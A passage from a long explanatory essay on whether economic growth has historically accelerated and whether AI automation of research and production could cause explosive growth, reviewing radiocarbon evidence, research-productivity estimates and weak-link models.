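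Garfinkel also estimated the scale effect B on the assumption that the figures were right, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time. B was not clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750, though it was clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most end dates, but this result depended mainly on the single observation for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

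These results are weak evidence against acceleration. The interval includes B = 0, which means exponential growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against Kremer's simplest model, with B = 1, than against slower acceleration.

Including the modern period makes B clearly positive, but that doesn't show that growth accelerated smoothly. Garfinkel notes that the same regression would also give a B above zero if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year. He concludes that the better-grounded datasets, mostly archaeological, conflict at least weakly with hyperbolic growth, and that we know little about growth before modern times.

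### Counting radiocarbon dates

Those archaeological datasets are independent of the *Atlas*. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can estimate the age of charcoal, seeds and bones. In 1987, John Rick proposed using the number of dated samples from each period as a guide to population. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP* gives the underlying assumption that more people leave more sites and more sites yield more dates. Each date is uncertain, so researchers usually spread it over a range of years and add the ranges together.

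According to Garfinkel, most of the resulting regional curves rise steeply for a short time and then level off or fall. Archaeologists often attribute the rise to intensive farming. The average growth rate over the few thousand years around each rise was about the same as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If growth had accelerated steadily, it would have been faster in the later period.

Individual studies also describe uneven population growth. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among buried skeletons, which rises when birth rates are high. The skeletons suggest about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a large change in population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu about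 a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming there.

However, population growth sometimes began before farming. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* reports long periods of little change alternating with four periods of growth and two of decline. It finds that population roughly doubled around the time people began to domesticate plants, but that the growth started earlier. This fits badly with the simple story that an invention removes a limit and population then jumps.

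The number of dates also depends on excavators' research questions and budgets, as *Probabilistic Reconstruction of Paleodemographic Signals* (2023) notes. In the global database used by *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Southern Asia has many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, which the paper attributes to biased sampling. Even a perfect sample would measure human activity rather than population size. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) points out that people might also leave more datable material because they traded more, worked more or used the same sites more often.

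The method is least helpful for the period when the AD 1 estimate matters most. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that the central Mediterranean record is harder to interpret after about 900 to 700 BC, because archaeologists use radiocarbon dating less systematically on later sites.

Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates track population reliably while people are changing how they live and what they make. He also objects that the supposed jumps come at different times in different regions. He adds that two exponential curves joined at a convenient date will fit many series that came from one noisy process. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the theories. Even if every regional jump was real, the world total could have risen smoothly, because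 jumps at different dates partly average out.

Genetic data are even less suitable. They can be used to estimate effective population size, which is related to genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another. A commenter made this objection to Garfinkel, who largely accepted it.

### When English productivity began to grow

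England has usable records of wages and population from the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose, because each remaining worker had more land. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved in between, wages should have been higher at the same population.

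In the simplest version of their method,

log productivity = log wage + 0.70 × log population + a constant

The 0.70 comes from how much wages rose when the Black Death reduced the population. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 62% (2^0.70 ≈ 1.62).

*When Did Growth Begin?* puts productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 in its main estimates. The simplest version of its model gives 4% and then 19%, because it attributes to productivity some growth that came from more capital and from coal replacing energy grown on land. An earlier version of the paper gave 4% and 18%. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on the model, but 1600 remains the most likely starting date.

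Growth that began two centuries before the factories is hard to reconcile with a sudden take-off around 1800, but it fits either a transition lasting several centuries or a smooth acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed average growth to change only twice, with one change fixed at 1810, so their method would show even a smooth acceleration as steps.

An estimate of zero growth before 1600 does not rule out very slow growth. The estimate's 95% range in the simple model runs from about −1% to 2% a decade. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, well inside that range. Acceleration at such low rates would be almost impossible to detect in one country's records.

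Even for England, estimates differ widely. Gregory Clark's series implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that output per person grew slowly from as early as 1270.

### What Roodman and Christiano replied

Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's review tests whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive B means acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important test. Poor data make a gentler acceleration harder both to refute and to confirm.

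Roodman also complained that critics rarely say what sort of errors their theories allow. Any curve fits any data if there are no limits on the errors. A serious test has to assume something about the errors, for example that they are independent of one another, which makes long runs of errors in the same direction unlikely. Kremer did check his errors, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was too dismissive in saying that Kremer's main regressions showed only that growth had increased.

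Roodman's model does not fully pass this kind of test, because output in 1820 was higher than the model predicts. One miss is weak evidence against the model, but Roodman conceded that growth may be best seen as a series of episodes. He still wanted a theory of how an economy's present state produces the next episode. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the beginnings of industry already existed 12,000 years ago but were too small to notice.

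Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be evidence of acceleration. He thought that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a smooth curve would predict. The remaining data show a clear increase over the very long run and clear acceleration after 1500. He preferred one noisy process to three separate exponentials because the exponentials need more parameters, and he thought they fit the data after 1500 very badly.

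At face value, the world series looks smooth. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fits a single hyperbola to Maddison's figures from 1000 to 1955 and finds no take-off. On a rough plot in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on trend. But Maddison gives no world figures between 1000 and 1500, so the early part of Nielsen's curve depends on two points, and the figure for AD 1 is 77% away from the curve.

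Garfinkel answered that the data after 1500 cannot distinguish between the theories, because growth would also accelerate during a transition lasting a few centuries. This is right, and it leaves Christiano relying mainly on simplicity. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one curve if the economy worked in much the same way throughout, but many historians doubt that it did.

### Britain, China and coal

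Garfinkel leans toward a single transition mainly because of what historians know about how economies worked. Before industry, nearly all energy came from crops, animals and firewood, which all depended on land. In England and Wales, energy use rose from 65 to 1,835 petajoules a year between 1560 and 1850, according to figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. Without coal, it would have risen only from 58 to 146. As Garfinkel accepts, coal can't explain why growth sped up before the nineteenth century, but it helps explain why growth didn't fade as it had after earlier booms.

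The Industrial Revolution was also very local. Most key inventions came from Britain, even though China had roughly thirty times as many people and should have had an advantage if more people simply produce more ideas. Historians usually find little technological progress in China at the time. China's population grew quickly in the eighteenth century, but largely because farmers could plant American crops on poor land. In one set of estimates, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

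Christiano replied that a theory covering ten thousand years need not explain which region industrialised first. Random events in Roodman's model can move the date of industrialisation by 500 years or more, so Britain's lead over China could have been luck. Christiano thinks China might well have industrialised within several more centuries. Because the model allows so much randomness, the history of one or two countries is weak evidence for or against it.

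### How much depends on the answer

Karnofsky has used the historical acceleration of economic growth to argue that explosive growth this century is plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he writes that he thinks his conclusions would still look about right, with somewhat weaker support, if better data showed that growth did not follow this accelerating pattern. Hanson's growth modes also suggest a dramatic change within a century or so, and most growth models imply explosive growth if machines could do all research and production, whatever happened in the past.

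This defence is stronger as a reply to the claim that growth must stay constant than as a forecast, since Karnofsky accepts that growth modes need not follow a regular pattern. If the Industrial Revolution removed a barrier that existed only once, his argument would depend almost entirely on the theory about machines.

Garfinkel thinks the case for a growth explosion is weaker than many people thought, but he doesn't find history reassuring. He thinks someone convinced that growth has jumped twice should consider it more likely than not that growth will jump again at some point. Christiano says the historical record supports only "maybe, maybe not" about rapid acceleration soon, and that nothing in the dispute changes this. They disagree more about what caused past growth than about what to expect next.

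### What better data could settle

The contrast between modern and pre-modern growth is secure. If the population estimate for 10,000 BC were ten times too high or too low, average population growth from then until 1700 would be 0.06% or 0.02% a year instead of 0.04%, still far below the 0.9% of 2023. A single region could grow much faster than the pre-modern average for a while, but such booms did not last. The *Atlas*, for example, has China's population doubling between 1000 and 1200, which is growth of about 0.35% a year.

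Population estimates do not firmly establish that growth accelerated between the spread of farming and about 1500. If B = 0.55, the growth rate should have become about 3.2 times as high between 1000 BC, when Kremer estimates there were 50 million people, and 1500, when he estimates there were 425 million, whereas if growth rose in a single modern step, the rate should not have increased at all over those years. A 1.5-fold error at one end of a thousand-year interval changes measured growth by 0.04 percentage points a year, nearly half the average rate between 1000 BC and 1500. An error of 10% would change it by only 0.01 points. Population totals accurate to within 10%, even for a few dates, would help considerably in distinguishing the two theories.

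China is the most promising place to look for better evidence. Christiano thought the Chinese population series was the only one in Garfinkel's review that could be informative by itself, and Guinnane cites a complaint that McEvedy and Jones ignored usable Chinese sources. Wage and population records from other countries could also show whether productivity outside England was flat before 1600.

Distinguishing several jumps from smooth acceleration requires evidence from many regions, dated in the same way. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) offers a method for identifying when the rate of dated samples changed, so researchers need not choose the turning points by eye. *Probabilistic Reconstruction of Paleodemographic Signals* proposes combining radiocarbon dates with settlement data in a single model that tracks the uncertainty in both. Jumps that consistently followed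 the same change in farming or energy use would favour distinct growth modes, while jumps with no common trigger would better fit Christiano's single noisy process.

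## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Economists can estimate how much research modern growth has required. These estimates bear on the difficulty parameter β, which helps determine whether growth fades or speeds up. The best-known estimates are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, where Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) use Jones's technology equation. They conclude that research effort has risen substantially while each researcher adds much less to growth than before.

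### From research spending to β

The figures below come from a 2017 working paper in which Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. In most growth models at the time, this ratio was assumed to be constant, which amounts to setting β to zero.

Official statistics cover research spending more fully than the number of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If spending is $10 billion and average earnings are $100,000, research effort equals 100,000 "effective" researchers. If spending and earnings both double, research effort stays the same.

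For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by investment in research and development, software, music, books and films. This effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity fell by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity, which is growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

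Computer chips show how the calculation leads to β. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is growth of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers needed to keep this up rose 18-fold. If we count the effort of 1971 as one unit, each unit produced 35 percentage points of growth in 1971 but only 35/18, or about 1.9 points, in 2014. The yearly fall in research productivity was

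ln(18) / 43 years ≈ 6.7%

In the technology equation with λ = 1, research productivity falls by β percent for each 1% improvement in technology. Dividing the two rates gives

β ≈ 6.7 / 35 ≈ 0.2

The table gives the main results. The ranges for crops come from using two measures of research effort, and the ranges for diseases come from counting either scientific publications or clinical trials. Bloom and colleagues don't estimate β for medicine because the estimate would depend on the units they chose for health gains.

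| Field | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
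| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | – |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −5.7 to −0.6 | – |
| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −7.2 to −3.7 | – |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips. Each doubling of chip density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 14%. For the whole economy, with a β of 3.4, each doubling of TFP raises the number of researchers needed to sustain the same growth rate more than tenfold. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry went through so many doublings, paid for by rapidly growing research budgets.

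Exceptions to the general decline include cotton, where research productivity rose on one measure of research effort, and two categories of cancer, where it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. The company figures are the weakest evidence, because Bloom and colleagues kept only decades in which a company grew, and because companies often grow more slowly as they mature, regardless of their research productivity.

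Research productivity fell both in the individual fields studied and across the whole economy. The case studies count against an older argument that the number of products grows with the economy, so researchers spread out among them and productivity within each field could stay constant. Another possibility is that each field runs down while people keep opening new ones, as electric power followed steam, but then productivity for the whole economy should hold steady, and it fell 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede one loophole, that all the extra research might have gone into improving existing products while a constant number of people kept inventing new kinds, but they think this unlikely in a growing economy.

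### The unit of an idea

Bloom and colleagues count ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. They admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the question of why a percentage gain should be the benchmark.

For chips, measured research productivity rises or falls depending on whether progress is counted in transistors added or in percentage growth. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density by about three million. An effective researcher in 2014 therefore added over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971, but contributed an eighteenth as much percentage growth.

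Measuring growth in absolute rather than percentage terms makes less difference for the whole economy, where technology has grown much more slowly. Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year, roughly tripling between the 1930s and the 2000s. Its percentage growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8, so its absolute yearly gain rose by a factor of about 1.7. Research effort rose 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 14. Even if growth is naturally additive, as Philippon argues, each researcher contributes much less than in the 1930s.

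Percentages are the right unit for judging whether exponential growth can continue, but they are a poor guide to whether scientists have become less inventive, because the same percentage gain is a larger absolute improvement when technology is more advanced.

### Counting research effort

Dividing spending by graduates' earnings counts a graduate's work in 1935 and in 2005 as the same amount of research. Adjusting spending for consumer prices instead would count graduates' higher pay as more research, on the view that the pay partly reflects greater skill. If graduates' earnings outpaced prices by 1% a year, this adjustment would raise the measured growth in research effort since the 1930s from 23-fold to about 48-fold and double the measured fall in research productivity.

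A change in who becomes a researcher could bias the count the other way. As research expands, it may draw in people with less talent for it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) find that this can lower average research productivity for a time even if ideas are no harder to find. If so, the decline would stop once the share of people in research stops rising. But this would explain the whole decline only if the average researcher were about 41 times less able than in the 1930s.

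Allowing for duplicated work lowers the estimate of β more modestly. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication (λ = 1). If λ is ¾ instead, β for the whole economy drops from 3.4 to about 2.7. But the forecast for steady growth hardly changes, because λ/β falls only from about 0.29 to 0.28.

TFP is also an imperfect measure of what research produces. It can change when workers and capital move between firms, even if no one invents anything. American producers also use foreign research, which the American spending figures leave out. Crop yields have a similar problem. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the hypothetical example of seed companies that keep developing better varieties while farmers, wary of the risk, don't buy them. Yields would stagnate, and the method would wrongly count this as a failure of research.

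### Patents instead of productivity

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to avoid this problem by studying separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They link confidential Census Bureau records on American companies to patents from 1977 onward. In their data, research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which matches the basic puzzle.

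Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but among listed companies, whose data Bloom and colleagues had used, they fell slightly below their initial level. Listed companies' share of American patents shrank from 63% to 55% over the period, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, so studies limited to either group leave out a growing share of invention.

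Because some patents have little value, Fort and colleagues also count breakthrough patents and citations from other firms. A breakthrough is a patent whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar, even among listed companies. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped sharply, but they were still above their starting level in 2011, when the data on them end.

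Fort and colleagues also found that when a given firm increased its research spending by 10%, it obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the 2010s. This shows that extra spending by one firm has not become less effective. It isn't a direct test of β, because in their model the effect of a growing worldwide stock of ideas would appear as a change common to all firms, after allowing for each firm's research.

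Fort and colleagues estimate that common change in 18 ways, using different measures of research and invention, and find a clear long-term decline in only two. One of the two uses patents granted after allowing for research spending, which is the comparison closest to the ordinary meaning of "harder to find". They acknowledge that this gives some support to the idea that patents have become harder to obtain. But the common change also reflects patent law and the state of the economy, so neither the decline in these two estimates nor its absence in the other 16 is decisive.

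Whether rising patents per dollar contradict Bloom and colleagues again depends on the units in which ideas are measured. They do if every patent improves technology by the same percentage. But in Romer's original model, where β is zero, each researcher produces new ideas in proportion to the existing stock. If the stock of patents doubled while patents per dollar rose by only half, a research dollar would add a quarter less to the stock in percentage terms. Fort and colleagues themselves relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock, so their results are compatible with a positive β.

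The two studies also cover different periods. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the decline they measured therefore happened before or near the start of the patent data.

### Markets as an alternative explanation

Fort and colleagues find that firms whose patent stocks grow faster also tend to raise their sales per worker faster, and that this relationship has not weakened. Growth that patents don't account for has fallen, especially after 2002. One explanation they suggest is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

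Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets, citing research by Ryan Decker and colleagues. They found that American firms' own productivity kept growing at its earlier pace while less productive firms gained market share. Suppose one firm produces $20 an hour per worker and another $10, and each employs half the workers. The average is $15. If the less productive firm's share of workers rises to 60%, the average falls to $14, although neither firm has become less productive.

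This could explain much of the slowdown since the 1970s. It is less convincing for the whole 41-fold fall in research productivity, because slower growth accounts for only a factor of 1.8. The rest comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that did not speed up growth. Markets could explain that only if they had become steadily worse at using ideas for seventy years, including the postwar decades when productivity grew fastest.

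Other recent work suggests that the difficulty of finding ideas rises and falls as new fields open. Fort and colleagues cite Fieler and Lee (2026), who find bursts of ideas after new patent classes appear. They also cite Teng (2025), who finds that drug researchers discover fewer new functional groups of molecules but make up for it by combining known ones, much as in Weitzman's model. β may therefore be an average over periods of easy and difficult discovery, in which case an estimate from one field or period may not apply to another.

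### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

A separate argument that discovery is slowing relies on citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by whether later work cited them alone or together with the earlier work they built on. If ten later papers cite a paper, and seven of them cite none of its sources while three do, it scores (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Papers that cite only the sources pull the score toward zero. A score of 1 means the work has completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means later authors always cite it along with them. Average scores fell steeply in every broad field the study covered.

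In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues traced the decline to gaps in the databases. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because the database lists no sources that the citing papers could also cite. Such records were more common among older works, though most of the original documents did contain references. For example, if 10% of old records have this fault and the others average zero, the average score is 0.1. If better record-keeping then cuts the share to 1%, the average drops to 0.01 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues found that these records, which a plotting error had hidden from the original charts, accounted for the reported decline.

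Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding the faulty records. Even so, the large size of the original decline is no longer good evidence. Reference lists have also grown longer, so later authors are more likely to cite both a paper and one of its sources. In any case, the scores are weak evidence about β, because a discovery can build closely on earlier work and still raise output a great deal.

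### What falling research productivity implies for growth

Research productivity has fallen for most of the last century while growth has stayed fairly steady, so the fall does not by itself imply stagnation. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In Jones's formula, growth fades only when research effort stops rising fast enough.

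Falling research productivity is also compatible with accelerating growth. Roodman points out that in his model growth can speed up even as the returns to investing in technology fall, because better technology makes all other inputs more productive, which allows more investment. With λ = 1 and β = 3.4, growth accelerates if each 1% improvement in technology leads to more than 3.4% more research effort.

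Pre-industrial economies may have been close to that threshold. In Kremer's model, the threshold for β is 3 if land's share of output is a third and 10 if it is a tenth, so with a β of 3.4, growth would gradually slow in the first case and speed up in the second. Nobody knows whether the 3.4 estimate, which comes from twentieth-century America, applies to ancient farmers, but the two cases show that a high β does not rule out past acceleration. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* goes further, inferring from the long-run acceleration of growth that people's ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. This inference depends on how strong the evidence for that acceleration is.

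Today, higher output does not automatically produce more research effort. If a country spends a constant share of its output on research and its output per person doubles, researchers' pay roughly doubles too, so the money pays for about the same number of researchers. Research effort then rises only if the workforce grows or a larger share of workers do research. Higher output could pay for ever more research only if research depended mainly on inputs, such as machines, that become cheaper relative to output as technology improves.

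## Whether automated research could bring back accelerating growth

Higher output once supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback broke down when richer people began having smaller families. Machines that could do research would restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers even if it can't easily produce more scientists. Growth economists who take the possibility of explosive growth seriously therefore usually expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI).

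### Automating all work or only software research

Suppose machines did every job, in factories as well as laboratories. Output Y would then depend only on technology A and the amount of capital K:

Y = A · K

Today, extra machines add less and less to output unless there are extra people to run them. In this economy, each new machine supplies its own labour, so doubling the machines doubles output. If people invest a share i of output each year and a share d of the capital wears out, then

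growth rate of capital = i · A − d

Capital therefore grows faster as technology improves. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates the American economy assuming that investment is 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. With those numbers, A starts at 0.4 and capital grows by 3% a year. If technology then improves by 2% a year, capital grows by 11% a year after 35 years and 27% after 70. If investment were instead 50% of output, capital would grow by 15% a year from the start.

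This acceleration doesn't require technology to improve faster than it does now. If the machines also do research, technology improves faster as their number rises, and the model reaches infinite output at a finite date. A large difficulty parameter β delays this outcome but can't prevent it, because capital supplies research effort at an ever faster rate.

The result is less certain if AI automates only research on AI software, using a fixed number of computer chips. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to A. The technology equation becomes

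growth rate of A = δ · A^λ · A^(−β) = δ · A^(λ−β)

Even if machines do all the research, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, and it slows if λ is smaller. With λ = 1 and the β of 0.2 estimated for computer chips, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 74%. With the β of 3.4 estimated for the whole American economy, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 81%.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding further improvements rises quickly enough. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models, while automating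 research alone might not.

Better software would also raise output, which would pay for more chips and more research in other fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate these effects together. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output in their model becomes infinite within six years. They call the simulation simple, and its result depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing.

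### Davidson's estimate

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimates a more than 10% chance that world output will grow by over 30% a year at some point before 2100. He thinks there is more than a 30% chance that AI able to replace human workers arrives in time for this to happen, and more than a one-in-three chance that such AI would then cause growth that fast.

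Most economists would have given a much lower figure. In the survey Davidson used, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gives the survey limited weight because it showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. They also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

One objection is that 30% growth is far outside past experience. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% around 1400 and 3% around 1900 was also unprecedented. The figure for 1400 is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the rise to 3% is well established. A related objection is that people have automated work for more than a century without growth speeding up. Davidson answers that an explosion would require much faster and wider automation than in the past. He adds that his models already allow for ideas getting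 harder to find.

Davidson was more persuaded by William Nordhaus, who looked in economic data for early signs of explosive growth and did not find them. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about twenty years. He also accepted that some obstacle might hold growth below 30% even with very capable AI, though he put the probability of this below one-half.

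Davidson's estimate is most dated in its assumptions about when human-level AI will arrive. It relied on forecasts that put the chance of this happening by 2080 at between 15% and 70%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark has a stake in the industry, and an AI that can build its successor might still be unable to do most other jobs. But if capable AI were certain to arrive this century, Davidson's overall estimate would rise from above 10% to above one-third, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about obstacles to growth.

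In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against a tenfold acceleration in economic growth and concluded that none decisively rules it out. They also thought nobody should be highly confident that it will happen, mainly because of uncertainty about regulation, physical inputs and the pace of automation.

### Tasks that resist automation

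The best argument against explosive growth is that output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs people to move, wash and comfort its patients. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in a model where automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. If even one essential task can't be automated or improved, it eventually limits the whole economy.

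Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Their calculations depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, no task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

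(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti give the example of AI taking over all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of output, and making that work free and unlimited. With σ set at 0.3, 1/(1 − s) is 1.5 and the exponent is about 0.43, so output rises by only 19% (the paper gives 18%).

This calculation leaves out the people and equipment that automation would free for other work. If they were equally productive in the remaining tasks, output of those tasks would rise by half, and total output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. The table shows the factor by which output would rise under both assumptions and for two values of σ.

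| Share of spending automated | σ = 0.3, other tasks unchanged | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.5, other tasks unchanged | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the share of software | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The true effect would probably be between the results of the two assumptions, since a programmer can become a carer but may not be a good one. Even so, the last row shows that weak links can prevent a permanent explosion while still allowing very fast growth for a while. If automating 95% of the economy took twenty years and σ were 0.3, the gain would amount to between 7% and 24% a year over that time. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

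### How slowly weak links give way

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Workers in this model can move between tasks. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. How quickly growth speeds up depends mainly on how much faster machines improve than people.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If that gap persists, growth would rise only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than under constant growth. If the gap everywhere were 9.5 points, as in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

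The second simulation already seems to put the acceleration too early. Growth in it starts at 4.2% in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030, while actual American output per person still grows by about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti describe the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them.

The slower simulation also has weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines took over tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each period, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, the estimated lead of machines over people in American business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

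The model's long-run growth rate also depends on population growth. In the main version, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth eventually settles at 19% a year. That rate is proportional to population growth, which the model holds at 1% a year forever, so the same formula would give zero if population stopped growing.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. But the expected pace of automation matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and mainly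 for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. A simulation based on the last seventy years can't settle whether AI will automate work faster than earlier machines did.

### Experiments, physical inputs and regulation

Research can have weak links of its own. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If each idea needs a large experiment, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and training data among the main reasons that software progress might slow.

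Better software may depend on more chips. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that software efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest AI systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, automated research on a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of useful improvements. But researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they expected more chips every year, and they might have looked for different ones if the supply had been fixed.

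Outside the laboratory, land, energy and factories take time to acquire, and governments may restrict AI. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Davidson replies that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that rapid growth in one country could be enough to accelerate world growth. If a country producing a tenth of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, its output would match that of the rest combined in about nine years. He adds that China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and that some businesses grow by 30% a year. These examples give limited support, because China was catching up with richer economies and a growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy.

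### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has already become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this but appears to be strengthening.

Their test generalises the comparison of λ with β. It multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the result exceeds 1:

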